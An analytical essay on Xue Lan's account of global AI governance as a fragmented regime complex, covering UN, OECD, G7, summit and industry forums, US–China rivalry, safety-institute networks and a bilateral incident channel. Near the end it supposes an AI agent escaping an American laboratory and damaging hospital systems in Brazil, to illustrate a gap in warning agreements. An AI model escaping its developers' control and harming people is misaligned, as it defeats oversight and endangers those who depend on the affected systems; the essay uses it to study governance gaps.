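# Xue Lan on the fragmented global governance of AI

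## What is a regime complex, and how has Xue Lan applied the idea to AI?

Xue Lan (薛澜) is a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing and advises the Chinese government on artificial intelligence. Much of his recent work concerns the global governance of AI, meaning the treaties, standards, declarations and voluntary commitments that governments, international organisations and companies use to try to steer the technology. In March 2024 he described this field as a regime complex, international relations scholars' term for a set of overlapping institutions that govern the same issue with no agreed hierarchy among them. He sees the number of organisations that claim a role in governing AI as one reason a global system is so hard to form.

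Xue knows some of the many bodies involved in AI governance from the inside. He is dean of Schwarzman College, an international graduate college at Tsinghua, and of the university's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG). Pekingnology's 2026 profile, *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, also lists him as chair of China's National Expert Committee on AI Governance, and Caixin's *财新亚洲愿景论坛2024-嘉宾*, a guest list for a 2024 conference, names him as a Counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet. The expert committee issued eight principles in 2019, according to *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* ("Global AI Governance and the Chinese Approach"), a 2024 draft position paper from I-AIIG and the Alibaba Group. They include fairness, privacy and "agile governance", which means regulation designed for quick adjustment as a technology changes. The Internet Governance Forum's *Mr. Lan Xue* lists a doctorate from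 Carnegie Mellon University in the United States and seats on the United Nations Committee of Experts on Public Administration and the leadership panel of the Forum itself, a UN venue for debate on internet policy.

### Regimes and regime complexes

In this literature, a regime is the set of principles, rules and decision procedures that states and others accept in one area of international affairs. Civil aviation comes close to having a single regime. Nearly every state is party to one treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, and one UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, sets the technical standards, so governments know where to seek a rule change.

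Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term "regime complex" in a 2004 study of plant genetic resources, the seeds and genes from which breeders develop new crops. No single body governs these resources. Governments long treated them as a common heritage, open to all, but then several sets of rules developed alongside each other. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity recognised each state's sovereign rights over the genetic resources on its territory. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property obliged members to give breeders of new plant varieties legal protection, through patents or a special system. A 2001 treaty under the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization created a shared pool for major food crops. The same seeds can fall under all three agreements, and no court or assembly has the authority to decide which prevails.

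Raustiala and Victor define a regime complex as several partially overlapping institutions that govern one issue area, with no hierarchy among them. They also explain how this structure affects negotiations. Diplomats never start from a clean slate, because neighbouring rules already exist. States take a proposal to whichever forum is likely to favour it, which scholars call forum shopping. Where two agreements might conflict, governments often keep the wording vague and resolve the conflict when they implement the rules.

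In 2011 Robert Keohane and Victor extended the idea to climate change, where the UN climate convention operates alongside the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the World Bank, meetings of the large economies and many bilateral deals. They placed such arrangements on a scale from a single integrated regime to a set of unconnected institutions, with regime complexes, whose parts are loosely linked, in between. They argued that where states want different things and nobody yet knows which policies work, a regime complex can adapt faster than a comprehensive treaty, and willing countries can go ahead on one part of the problem without waiting for agreement on the rest. They accepted that regime complexes can also work badly, and proposed judging each one by criteria such as coherence, accountability and fairness.

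A regime complex is a structure that may or may not be fragmented, and the difference matters a good deal for AI. Fragmentation is a defect in which poor coordination produces rules that conflict, repeat one another or leave gaps. Suppose two countries, neither with authority over the other, each require a safety test before a company may release an AI model. The harm depends on how the two authorities coordinate. If each accepts the other's results, there is little harm. If each insists on its own test, the company does the same work twice, and if the tests make incompatible demands, it may be unable to release the same model in both countries. If neither test covers some serious danger, there is a gap.

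AI governance has the structure of a regime complex. I-AIIG and Alibaba name the OECD (a club of mostly rich market economies), UNESCO, the World Health Organization, the International Telecommunication Union and the World Economic Forum as organisations that have put forward principles or norms for AI. They observe that existing institutions do most of the work and new ones support them. They also call international AI governance dispersed and inefficient, and they give two reasons, both to do with states. First, countries differ in technology, industry and administration, so their priorities differ and sometimes clash. Second, because AI might make one country the outright winner of a technological revolution, many governments look for rules that other countries will accept but that still favour their own industry. If they are right, merging the organisations would not solve the problem,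 because the same governments would bring the same disagreements into the merged body.

### The statement of March 2024

Xue spoke on 24 March 2024 at the China Development Forum, an annual meeting in Beijing at which a research centre of the State Council brings Chinese policymakers together with foreign executives and scholars. The fullest Chinese account is in the minutes of the session, the China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024) ("Seminar on AI Development and Governance"). Xue began from a general point, that global governance often involves a regime complex (机制复合体), and offered AI as a typical example. The argument then runs as follows:

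1. No country, international organisation or company can solve the problem alone.
2. Professional bodies, international organisations, companies and others have an interest in the field and some capacity to act, and all of them want a part in governing it.
3. These organisations may have no relation of subordination to one another.
4. Their work may overlap, or even conflict.
5. A global governance system is therefore very difficult to form.

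Geopolitechs (2024), an English-language newsletter, later published a longer version of the remarks with two illustrations. Xue asked whether the United Nations was "the biggest", and answered that it might not be able to manage many businesses. The Chinese government, he went on, can regulate Chinese businesses but not American ones. The two illustrations bring out different problems. The UN could stand at the head of every other organisation and still have no hold over the companies that build AI. A national government does have that hold, but only within its own jurisdiction. So a ranking of the existing organisations would not be enough for Xue's purposes. Somebody would also need authority that reaches as far as the technology does. (The English version leaves out the term "regime complex", and anyone who reads only that version could take the passage for an ordinary complaint about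 too many organisations.)

Xue also applies the idea more widely than Raustiala and Victor did. They dealt mainly with agreements among states, while he counts companies among those trying to govern, and in the Geopolitechs version foundations as well. There is a good case for including companies in AI governance, since developers write safety rules for their own models and know more about those models than any regulator does. But it is also awkward, because a company that helps govern AI must itself be governed, and Xue's five steps do not separate the two roles.

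The last step of this argument is the weakest. Overlap and the absence of hierarchy make a single, unified system hard to form, almost by definition. It is less clear that they make effective governance hard, and Keohane and Victor had given reasons to doubt it. Xue was also cautious about the facts. According to the minutes, he said that the organisations *may* lack a hierarchy and that their work *may* conflict, and he named no pair of AI rules that contradict each other. Geopolitechs reports that he listed four recent measures: China's interim rules on generative AI of August 2023; the American executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the most powerful systems to notify the federal government when they train them; the Bletchley declaration of November 2023, which 28 countries and the European Union signed; and the EU's AI Act. (He dated the Act's entry into effect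 to March 2024, but the European Parliament approved it that month and it entered into force in August.) The list is good evidence that separate authorities were acting within months of one another, but it does not show that their rules conflict.

### One challenge among five

The regime complex was the fourth of five challenges that Xue named at the forum. The first was mismatched pace, because AI develops very fast while every law has to go through rounds of argument and consultation. In a lecture on 1 April 2024, which Geopolitechs also reports, he recalled that in 2020 some technical experts still thought it was too early to talk about governance. ChatGPT changed that. Xue co-wrote *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, published in *Science* in 2024, with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, among others. He summed up its message as a need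 to push for global governance now.

The second challenge he described was information asymmetry. Companies do not know what worries the government most, the government does not know what risks the technology may bring, and at times the two sides share "common ignorance" (共同无知), in the China Development Research Foundation's wording. Xue's point was that because both sides can lack the knowledge, AI regulation may not fit the usual picture of companies hiding things and officials looking for them.

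The third was cost asymmetry. It costs little to misuse AI and a great deal to guard against misuse. In both accounts of the speech, Xue also says that prevention costs far more than the harm it might avert. Taken literally, that would be an argument against prevention, which he cannot have meant, because he went on to recommend more safety research. The claim makes sense only as a comparison between the attacker's costs and the defender's.

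The fifth was geopolitics, meaning the technological rivalry between China and the United States. Geopolitechs lists only four challenges and reports the remarks on geopolitics separately, but the minutes list all five. Treating geopolitics as its own item gives Xue two explanations for the state of global governance. One is the rivalry, and the other is that the organisations overlap with no ranking among them, a problem that would remain even if the rivalry ended, just as the rivalry would outlast any reordering of the organisations.

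By contrast, a government would face the first three challenges even if there were no other countries, though the fourth probably makes them worse. A rule that is slow to pass in one legislature will be slower still when several bodies must agree, and a regulator who knows little about domestic companies is unlikely to know more about foreign ones.

Xue also offered five remedies, but for the fourth challenge the minutes give only a brief call to strengthen global governance. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, was more specific on the same panel. He divided AI governance into multilateral, bilateral and unilateral levels and gave each its own tasks, such as a framework agreement at the bilateral level and a comprehensive American law on data privacy and security at the unilateral level. The absence of such clear levels is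 central to Xue's account, but he also offered no method at the forum.

### Earlier uses of the idea

Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai scholar of international cyber policy, and John Mallery of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied regime-complex theory to global AI governance before Xue did, in an article published in 2018, six years before the forum. They translated "regime complex" as 体制复合体, while Xue uses 机制复合体. Because 机制 on its own usually means "mechanism", the link to the Western literature can easily be lost when a Chinese text is translated into English.

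By the spring of 2024 the idea was in wide use. Three days before Xue spoke, Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, predicted that the world would probably get a "less elegant" regime complex for AI, with several institutions within and across different functional areas, rather than one tidy solution. That May the Chinese journal *战略决策研究* (2024) ("Journal of Strategy and Decision-Making") published an article by Gui Changni on the construction of a regime complex for AI, in a group of papers that Lu had helped to organise. The term can be used with different attitudes. Klein and Patrick were making a forecast, the word "construction" in Gui's title suggests something that ought to be built, and Xue, at the forum, was describing a difficulty.

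Xue had already applied the concept to human genetic data, in a 2019 study with Yu Hanzhi published in the journal *Global Governance*. Yu later co-wrote *Global governance for digital sequence information on genetic resources* (Qin, Yu and Wu, 2023), about genetic sequences in digital form, which researchers can use without the physical plant or microbe. Qin, Yu and Wu note that every available definition of such information excludes human sequences. They cite the 2019 study to explain that human genes belong to other regimes, mainly because of genetic privacy. The same kind of data can therefore fall under different rules depending on whether it came from a person or a plant.

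AI also has borders of this sort, but they depend more on how a system is used than on its origin. UNESCO has issued guidance on generative AI in education and research, and the World Health Organization has its own principles for AI, so different guidance may apply to a school and a hospital that use the same model.

Xue moved toward AI in two further articles. In 2023 he wrote about international rule-making for emerging technologies, particularly the choice of path and the strategy for taking part. In 2024 he, Jia Kai and Yu wrote about what they called a new stage in the global governance of AI, covering its features, its deficits and the direction reform should take. Chinese writers on world politics often use "deficit" to mean the gap between the governance a problem needs and the governance it gets.

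A fourth article, Xue and Zhao (2024), in *人工智能国际治理* ("International Governance of AI"), comes closest to the forum statement. Xue and Zhao Jing see international AI governance as developing within a framework of "stakeholder governance", in which companies and other organisations take part alongside governments, but with elements of strategic competition between sovereign states. These points repeat the fourth and fifth challenges. Xue and Zhao also mention spillover between domestic and global issues, and friction between old and new ways of governing. Their proposals include "building connection bodies", which would address the fragmentation without replacing the regime complex. This goes further than the forum's general call to strengthen global governance.

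In October 2026 Xue returned to the subject in an essay for general readers, *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* ("Global AI Governance: Present State and Opportunities"). He wrote that AI governance had moved that year from forming consensus to building institutions. In a regime complex this shift has drawbacks as well as benefits, because each new institution has to find a place among those that already claim authority over AI.

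## Why do many AI forums produce so few effective rules?

In his October 2026 essay, Xue sorts the bodies that already deal with AI into the UN process, the AI summits, regional governance and industry self-regulation, and writes that none has worked well so far. He thinks their growing number has made matters worse, because they overlap and nobody coordinates them. At the forum in 2024 he had said only that such organisations might overlap or conflict.

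### The forums and their instruments

The UN has two new AI bodies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together for talks, and a scientific panel assesses the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities. Both stem from the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024. The OECD's 2019 AI Principles are ethical recommendations. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed a code of conduct through its Hiroshima Process in 2023 for companies that build advanced models. The OECD then developed a system for companies to report how they follow the code. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a Brookings Institution paper, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) counted 44 countries that support the OECD principles and 49 governments outside the G7 that support the code.

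| Forum | Members | Main instrument | Legal force | Weakness Xue names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | All UN member states, with other stakeholders; experts on the panel | Discussions and scientific assessments | None | Lacks the resources to carry out decisions; procedures may be too slow |
| OECD AI Principles | 44 countries | Recommendation of 2019 | Non-binding | None found |
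| G7 Hiroshima Process | The G7, with 49 other governments in support | Code of conduct and company reports | Voluntary | None found |
| AI summit series | Varies: 28 countries and the EU at Bletchley, 89 countries and two international organisations in India | Declarations; company commitments from Seoul | Voluntary | Still only a place for discussion; binds no one |
| Industry self-regulation | Companies, sometimes with researchers and civil society | Company safety rules and joint guidance | Voluntary | No public accountability |

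Neither the OECD nor the G7 appears in Xue's October essay, the minutes of his 2024 remarks, or the 2026 speech on AI in society that Pekingnology translated. He may count them as regional governance. *Weaving a global network of AI governance* (ai-ethics-and-governance.institute, 2023), which Xue did not write, puts the OECD in that category. In 2024, Xue's institute (I-AIIG) and Alibaba recommended respecting and making good use of existing frameworks such as the OECD's, but Xue was not an author of that paper either.

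None of the five can compel a company to do anything. Their principles are also often loosely worded, which makes them easy to sign. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, a policy paper in the journal *International Affairs*, give the example of fairness, which every G20 government supports. In the EU it led toward bans on facial recognition, while China, in the name of social stability, permits systems that recognise a person's ethnicity.

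### The missing middle layer

Xue traces the poor results to a conflict between broad inclusion and effective rules. A forum open to every government can claim to speak for the world, but it has trouble getting anything done. He argues that the system lacks a middle layer, a body that has broad legitimacy and can also carry out decisions.

The UN has legitimacy, and Xue credits it with listening to all sides and building consensus. In March 2026 he told a UN consultation that the Global Dialogue was "both timely and important", according to I-AIIG's *Professor Xue Lan Addresses UN Global Dialogue Consultation on AI Governance* (2026). But he complains that the UN has few means of putting an agreement into practice, and he doubts that its strict procedures can keep up with the technology. The record supports these criticisms. The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 July 2026, some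 22 months after governments had agreed to the compact. All 193 members of UNESCO, a UN agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but Roberts and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter of them went on to work with UNESCO on the policy tools it proposed. The rest faced no consequences because the recommendation is non-binding.

Summits can set an agenda quickly, and about three times as many countries signed the declaration in India in February 2026 as signed the one at Bletchley in 2023. But Xue judges that, after four meetings, the summits are still a place to discuss things.

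Self-regulation is faster than the UN but less accountable. A company can rewrite its safety rules in a week without approval from any public authority. Companies do not solve the accountability problem by forming groups. In 2020, the digital rights group Access Now left the Partnership on AI, an organisation of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, after concluding that membership was not changing how the companies behaved.

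The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, faces the same trade-off. It produced a binding convention on AI in 2024, so it has the legal force that the summits lack, but it has weak legitimacy outside its member states. Roberts and colleagues point out that states with no part in drafting earlier Council of Europe conventions have refused to ratify them and pressed for a UN process instead.

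Xue's diagnosis describes the forums well, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why rules are weak. Within its own territory, the EU has a directly elected parliament, courts and the power to fine companies, which is roughly what he wants the middle layer to have. Yet it agreed to postpone the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems until the end of 2027. Xue himself cites this delay as proof that most economies retreat when regulation threatens the competitiveness of their industry. If so, a global body with the same powers would come under the same pressure.

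Governments also helped make the UN weak. A draft of the Global Digital Compact proposed a fund for AI capacity-building under the UN Secretariat, but Kerry and colleagues report that the General Assembly did not support it. The final compact also left out a proposed UN body to coordinate AI standards. So the middle layer may be missing because enough governments prefer not to have one.

### Three difficulties in governing AI

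In their 2024 article, Xue and Zhao attribute the problem to AI itself. They argue that AI differs from ordinary emerging technologies in its technical characteristics and the number of issues it touches, and they name three difficulties that result.

One reason is that no country has the practical experience or the capacity to lead. International rules often start from the practice of a country that has already regulated the matter at home, and in early 2024 hardly any country had done so for AI. Experience is less scarce now. China was already registering generative models at that time (117 by April 2024, according to I-AIIG and Alibaba), and the EU has been bringing its AI Act into effect in stages. The capacity to lead is still scarce, since neither China nor the EU can get the other, or the United States, to adopt its approach to regulation.

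Another reason is that domestic and global issues increasingly affect each other. The delay to the AI Act is a later example. Worry about foreign competitors weakened a domestic law, and the weaker law then gave other governments less reason to be strict. Diplomats at a summit can do little about this, because legislatures and ministries at home make the decisions that matter.

The remaining difficulty is a conflict between old and new ways of governing technology. Under the older approach, lawmakers define a product and its dangers, write a rule and expect it to last. This works badly for AI because outside developers can retrain a model after its release and give it abilities its maker never tested. A treaty's definitions could therefore be out of date before enough states had ratified it. Xue favours agile governance, which is meant to avoid this problem, but constant revision is hard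 under UN procedure because each change may need the consent of many governments.

A new body in the middle layer would face the same difficulties: little experience to draw on in writing rules, governments under pressure at home, and a technology that keeps changing.

### Two developers, two sets of promises

The practical effect is easier to see from the position of companies such as OpenAI, in San Francisco, and Zhipu AI, a Beijing start-up that I-AIIG and Alibaba place in the first tier of Chinese developers.

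The UN Dialogue includes both companies' governments but puts no obligation on either company. The United States supports the OECD principles. China is not an OECD member, but as part of the G20 it committed to principles drawn from the OECD's, so the two governments have accepted similar language at this very general level.

OpenAI and Zhipu begin to face different expectations at the G7. OpenAI was among the companies that made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023, and the Hiroshima code grew out of those commitments. China is not a G7 member, so although Zhipu could choose to follow the code, nobody with authority over the company is asking it to.

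Kerry and colleagues note that China signed the Bletchley declaration but stayed out of the Seoul declaration of 2024. But OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu both signed a separate text for companies at Seoul, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and to hold back a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. This is the most specific promise the two companies share, but each sets its own threshold and no common inspector checks them.

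Industry self-regulation is also split between American and Chinese bodies. OpenAI helped found the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work on advanced models. China has had an AI industry alliance since 2017, and Roberts and colleagues found no Chinese company in the Partnership on AI, which they took as a sign that two separate governance ecosystems were forming.

The binding rules come from governments that control access to a market, and none of the forums in the table has that control. Zhipu has to register its model with the Chinese authorities before it offers a chatbot to the public in China. The standards behind registration call for a bank of at least 4,000 test questions and a pass rate of 95 per cent or more, according to I-AIIG and Alibaba. The EU's AI Act can apply to both companies if they offer their models in the EU.

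The comparison supports part of Xue's case. OpenAI has made several overlapping sets of promises, Zhipu has made fewer, and no forum checks both companies against the same standard. Xue adds that countries test models by different methods, so their safety findings on the same model are hard to compare. These examples show repetition and gaps, but it is harder to find an outright conflict, in which one forum asks a company to do what another forbids. Neither Xue's essay nor his 2024 remarks identify one.

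### The Paris Call and the idea of an AI agency

A month after the essay appeared, a new declaration tested its diagnosis. On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call, on the safety of advanced AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies among the signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Dutch government's list, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for nine countries, and omits Japan's Sakana AI, for nine companies. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* reports that the text remains open to new signatories, which may explain the extra countries. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the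 meeting, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models (the most capable ones) and say they will publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format. Developers commit to having a way to shut a model down, even during training or internal use, and to supporting independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The declaration also refers to exploring whether a mechanism for cooperating on serious incidents would help. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, told Stanciuc's outlet that it lacked teeth.

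The Paris Call closely fits Xue's account. It states, much as he did in 2024, that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone, but it creates no body to manage them jointly. Nine governments back it, which gives it less legitimacy than the UN, and it has no more power than the summits.

One clause instead commits the signatories to ensuring compliance with safety standards that competent national authorities have established or recognised, under those authorities' oversight. This would rely on national regulators for enforcement, making an international enforcer less necessary. But the most important national authority for OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft is the American government, which has not signed.

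The declaration also suggests that the forums take some account of one another. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) names the Hiroshima Process, the Seoul commitments and a UN Security Council meeting of 23 September as groundwork. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 would bring in the United States and China, but it would also add another forum.

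Kerry and colleagues list António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, among those who want a more ambitious body, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to regulate the large general-purpose models on which other AI products depend. The IAEA sets standards for nuclear energy, monitors compliance and controls access to materials, so a counterpart for AI would have much of the executive power that Xue says the UN lacks. Roberts and colleagues doubt that it would work, because AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to nuclear material and governments do not agree about its dangers as they did about those of nuclear weapons. Even the IAEA, founded in 1957, gained substantive powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. An AI agency could likewise wait a decade for the power to enforce anything.

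### Is fragmentation harmful?

Kerry and colleagues disagree that having more forums and no coordinator makes governance worse. They call attempts to consolidate AI governance premature and defend a "network of networks", in which many groups work in parallel. If one fails, others carry on, and governments can see which approaches succeed. Their best evidence is that ideas have moved between forums without anyone directing the whole process. A Japanese proposal to the G7 in 2016 led to the OECD principles, which the G20 then drew on. In 2023, American companies' promises to the White House fed into the Hiroshima code. Another 49 governments backed the code, and the OECD built its reporting system. Kerry and colleagues also point out that the internet works without a central governing body.

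Xue could answer that the internet's technical standards are almost self-enforcing, because a network that ignores them loses its connection to everyone else, whereas a developer that ignores a safety code keeps its customers. He could add that most of the sequence took place among the G7 and its partners. Kerry and colleagues expect the deepest cooperation among like-minded allies and only narrow common ground in wider groups, and they warn that companies may exploit differences between rules. A network of willing participants does not cover gaps like the one between American and Chinese developers. Like Kerry and colleagues, Xue does not want a single organisation to run everything.

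The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* goes further and gives up the aim of a coherent global system. It expects the governance that matters to develop where people use AI, such as in banks making credit decisions, pharmaceutical laboratories and city governments. This contradicts Xue's premise that AI is a problem no country can solve alone. The article is probably right about many uses, since a bank in Brazil and a hospital in Norway have little need for common rules. It offers much less on dangers that cross borders or arise before anyone deploys a model. Xue's example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find software vulnerabilities on a large scale without human direction. A hospital's rules for buying software will not protect it from an attacker with such a model.

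Roberts and colleagues are closest to Xue's view. Like him, they call AI governance a regime complex, which they consider weak, and they share his complaint that its parts work in isolation. For example, four bodies write technical standards for AI, so companies can choose the one that suits them. But they do not think isolation is always harmful, since negotiators on autonomous weapons have little reason to coordinate with committees that write risk-management standards for businesses. It does harm when several bodies claim authority over the same question, as with general principles for AI.

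They reject Xue's premise that the system needs a body with both legitimacy and executive power. They argue that a new institution could divide authority further, and that improving coordination among existing institutions should take priority over creating new ones to fill gaps. They cite climate policy, where governments spent decades on central bargaining, failed at Copenhagen in 2009, and then made more progress by encouraging action at many levels. For AI, they suggest that the OECD provide expert guidance as a stopgap, ideally at the G20's request, because some states would otherwise ignore advice from a mainly European organisation.

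Xue would most likely reply that expert guidance helps only if governments act on it, and that the plan depends on China accepting the work of an organisation it does not belong to. Roberts and colleagues recognise this problem and doubt that the G20 would give the OECD such a mandate, though China's growing contact with the OECD gives them some hope. They also concede that participants in a regime complex can break their promises, as governments and companies have done on climate. But Xue has to show that a new organisation would do better. The one he has in mind is WAICO, and he calls its founding in July 2026 an important step toward filling the gap.

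## How does rivalry between the United States and China divide AI governance?

Any new body, including WAICO, has to work between two governments that treat AI as a contest. Xue's October 2026 essay describes how this contest affects governance. He refers to "technologically leading countries" without naming the United States, but the policies he lists are American: deregulation and heavy investment at home, export controls and limits on investment abroad, and "full-stack" AI exports. A stack is the set of layers an AI service runs on, from chips and data centres to models and applications.

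### How governance becomes part of the competition

In Xue's account, a government that sees winning at AI as a matter of national security denies its rivals chips and capital, and offers other countries a complete package from its own companies. Once a country has bought the package, leaving it is expensive. Xue says this replaces coordination between governments with "ecosystem lock-in." Governments could agree on how to test a model for dangerous abilities, for example, but under lock-in the answer depends on whose products a country uses. He concludes that the great powers hold different positions on governance, and that one of them also uses the language of governance to disguise a technological blockade.

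The Trump administration describes the export policy in similar terms in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, but judges it very differently. The plan proposes to export the full stack, including standards, to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance", and warns that these countries will otherwise turn to America's rivals. It also complains that Chinese companies have influenced international bodies to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. An executive order that month created the export programme, with the stated aim of reducing the world's dependence on AI from America's adversaries. So Xue is right that the policy is meant to build an alliance and that the exports include standards.

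Xue is less fair about export controls. When the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, it said that China used such technology to build military systems, including weapons of mass destruction, and to commit human rights abuses. If that is true, the controls have a security purpose, whatever their effect on American companies. Xue puts "national security" in quotation marks and does not answer the argument.

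Safety and winning are hard to separate as motives, even in what American officials say. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent, the treasury secretary, argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened the chip controls again, with new rules that cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent added that China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) expect more controls to speed up China's self-sufficiency. The probable result is two separate technology stacks, which is the division Xue fears, although China would have built its own by choice.

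Xue's criticism of lock-in could also apply to China. He complains that some countries offer the developing world "empowerment" that is really dependence. Yet in a July interview with the *People's Daily*, which Pekingnology (2026) translated, he said that Chinese companies might go to developing countries to deploy AI systems and build the infrastructure, and would grow by doing so. One real difference is that China's leading models are often open, so a user can download one and keep running it without the developer's permission. But a country that relies on Chinese companies for its data centres would also find it expensive to switch.

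### The split among safety institutes

Xue's most specific evidence of bloc formation is that the institutes that study and test advanced models for dangerous abilities are dividing into camps. He says the "International Network of AI Safety Institutes" is not inclusive, India is preparing its own "Global South AI safety network", and the major countries' researchers have little connection with one another. He adds that technology controls and limits on exchange have disrupted joint research and testing, but gives no examples.

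The international network changed its name in December 2025, so Xue's essay uses the old one. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members, as listed in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. (AISI is the British institute.)

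Neither China nor India belongs to the network, which supports Xue's complaint. But Kenya is a member, and Xue cites no case in which the network rejected an applicant, so it is not simply an American bloc or a club of rich countries. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses the American institute, CAISI, says openly that CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

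In 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance document, for outside organisations that test models. The guidance covers how to define the purpose of a test, choose benchmarks, draw out everything a model can do, and keep proper records. It also covers how to make results comparable, including the settings under which a model runs and the criteria for scoring its answers. If one institute gives a model ten attempts at writing a cyberattack and another gives it one, they may reach opposite conclusions, which is the problem behind Xue's complaint about national test methods. The guidance should reduce this problem among the ten members, and Chinese testers could use it too because the document is public. However, a government would still not have to accept another country's test, even if the results were comparable.

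China's counterpart to these institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), started in February 2025 around the Paris AI summit. It is a network of existing universities and laboratories, including Tsinghua, whereas AISI is a government body with its own testing staff. Xue was one of the senior figures behind CnAISDA, along with the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying. His essay describes a split among safety institutes but does not mention CnAISDA, so it leaves out the Chinese side, which he knows well. However, the international network held its first meeting, without China, in November 2024, before CnAISDA started.

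India's plan for a Global South network does not fit well into a division between two camps. India has its own disputes with China and has not simply followed the United States, and the network would be a third grouping. India would still have its reasons for wanting the network even if Washington and Beijing reached an agreement.

### Why Xue wants the two powers to agree first

Xue's plan nevertheless starts with the United States and China. He argues that they are the only countries able to build the whole AI stack, and that agreements reached first among great powers have often become the foundation of global regimes.

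The claim about the stack is roughly right for frontier models but too strong for hardware. American chip designers rely on factories in Taiwan and on Dutch machines that print the most advanced circuits. China is trying to replace those suppliers, and Bessent thinks its chips are probably "many years behind". A few other governments therefore influence what either power can build. Xue's remarks in Washington in April 2026 also weaken the claim. He said disruptive innovation could change the landscape entirely and bring companies from other countries to the front. If he is right, rules made for two countries might soon leave out an important developer.

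Xue gives no historical example of a great-power agreement that grew into a regime, but climate policy offers evidence both for and against his case. In November 2014 the United States and China announced their emissions targets together, which helped make the Paris Agreement possible a year later. At Copenhagen in 2009, the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa worked out an accord in a small group and presented it to the full conference. Several excluded governments objected, and the conference merely "took note" of the text. The outcomes differed partly because other governments could still write their own pledges and negotiate the treaty after the 2014 announcement, whereas in Copenhagen they received a finished document.

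Most states would be excluded from AI negotiations between the United States and China, and Xue himself complains that developing countries are structurally absent from AI governance. He wants the two powers to begin and the UN and other forums to take up the results. A deal between the two might still leave out what other countries need. For example, if an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and damaged hospital systems in Brazil, a bilateral warning agreement would require the United States to warn China but not Brazil.

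The American government has also rejected the second half of Xue's sequence, in which a bilateral agreement becomes the foundation of a wider system. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supports dialogue with China but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). In November Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

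### From notifying risks to reporting incidents

Xue proposed that the two governments begin with a mechanism for notifying each other of risks from frontier models. He expected it to be a priority in the first round of talks, and called it technical and non-political but enough to create basic strategic trust. Harder subjects, such as managing competition, would come later.

The talks grew out of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi Jinping agreed to open a government dialogue on AI. Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising, while specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* saw uncertain promise in the new channels. (The Biden administration had held one round of AI talks with China in Geneva in May 2024.)

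The talks planned for mid-September took place within the eighth round of economic and trade consultations between the two countries. A spokesman for China's commerce ministry said on 24 September, in a report carried by ifeng, that this was their first dialogue on AI. The setting supports Xue's claim that competition has absorbed governance, but the talks also show that a forum built for rivalry can produce an agreement on safety. Bessent pressed for an incident channel at these meetings, and the leaders approved one when they met in Washington later that week. They also set up a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next exchange due by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments confirmed the channel.

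Xue evidently wrote his essay, published on 8 October, before the leaders' summit, because it refers to the meeting as still to come. His forecast was close, though a channel for incidents is narrower than a mechanism for risks. If a developer discovered, months before release, that its new model could break into power grids, the government could pass on a warning at that point under Xue's proposal, whereas an incident channel might not be used until somebody used the model in an attack.

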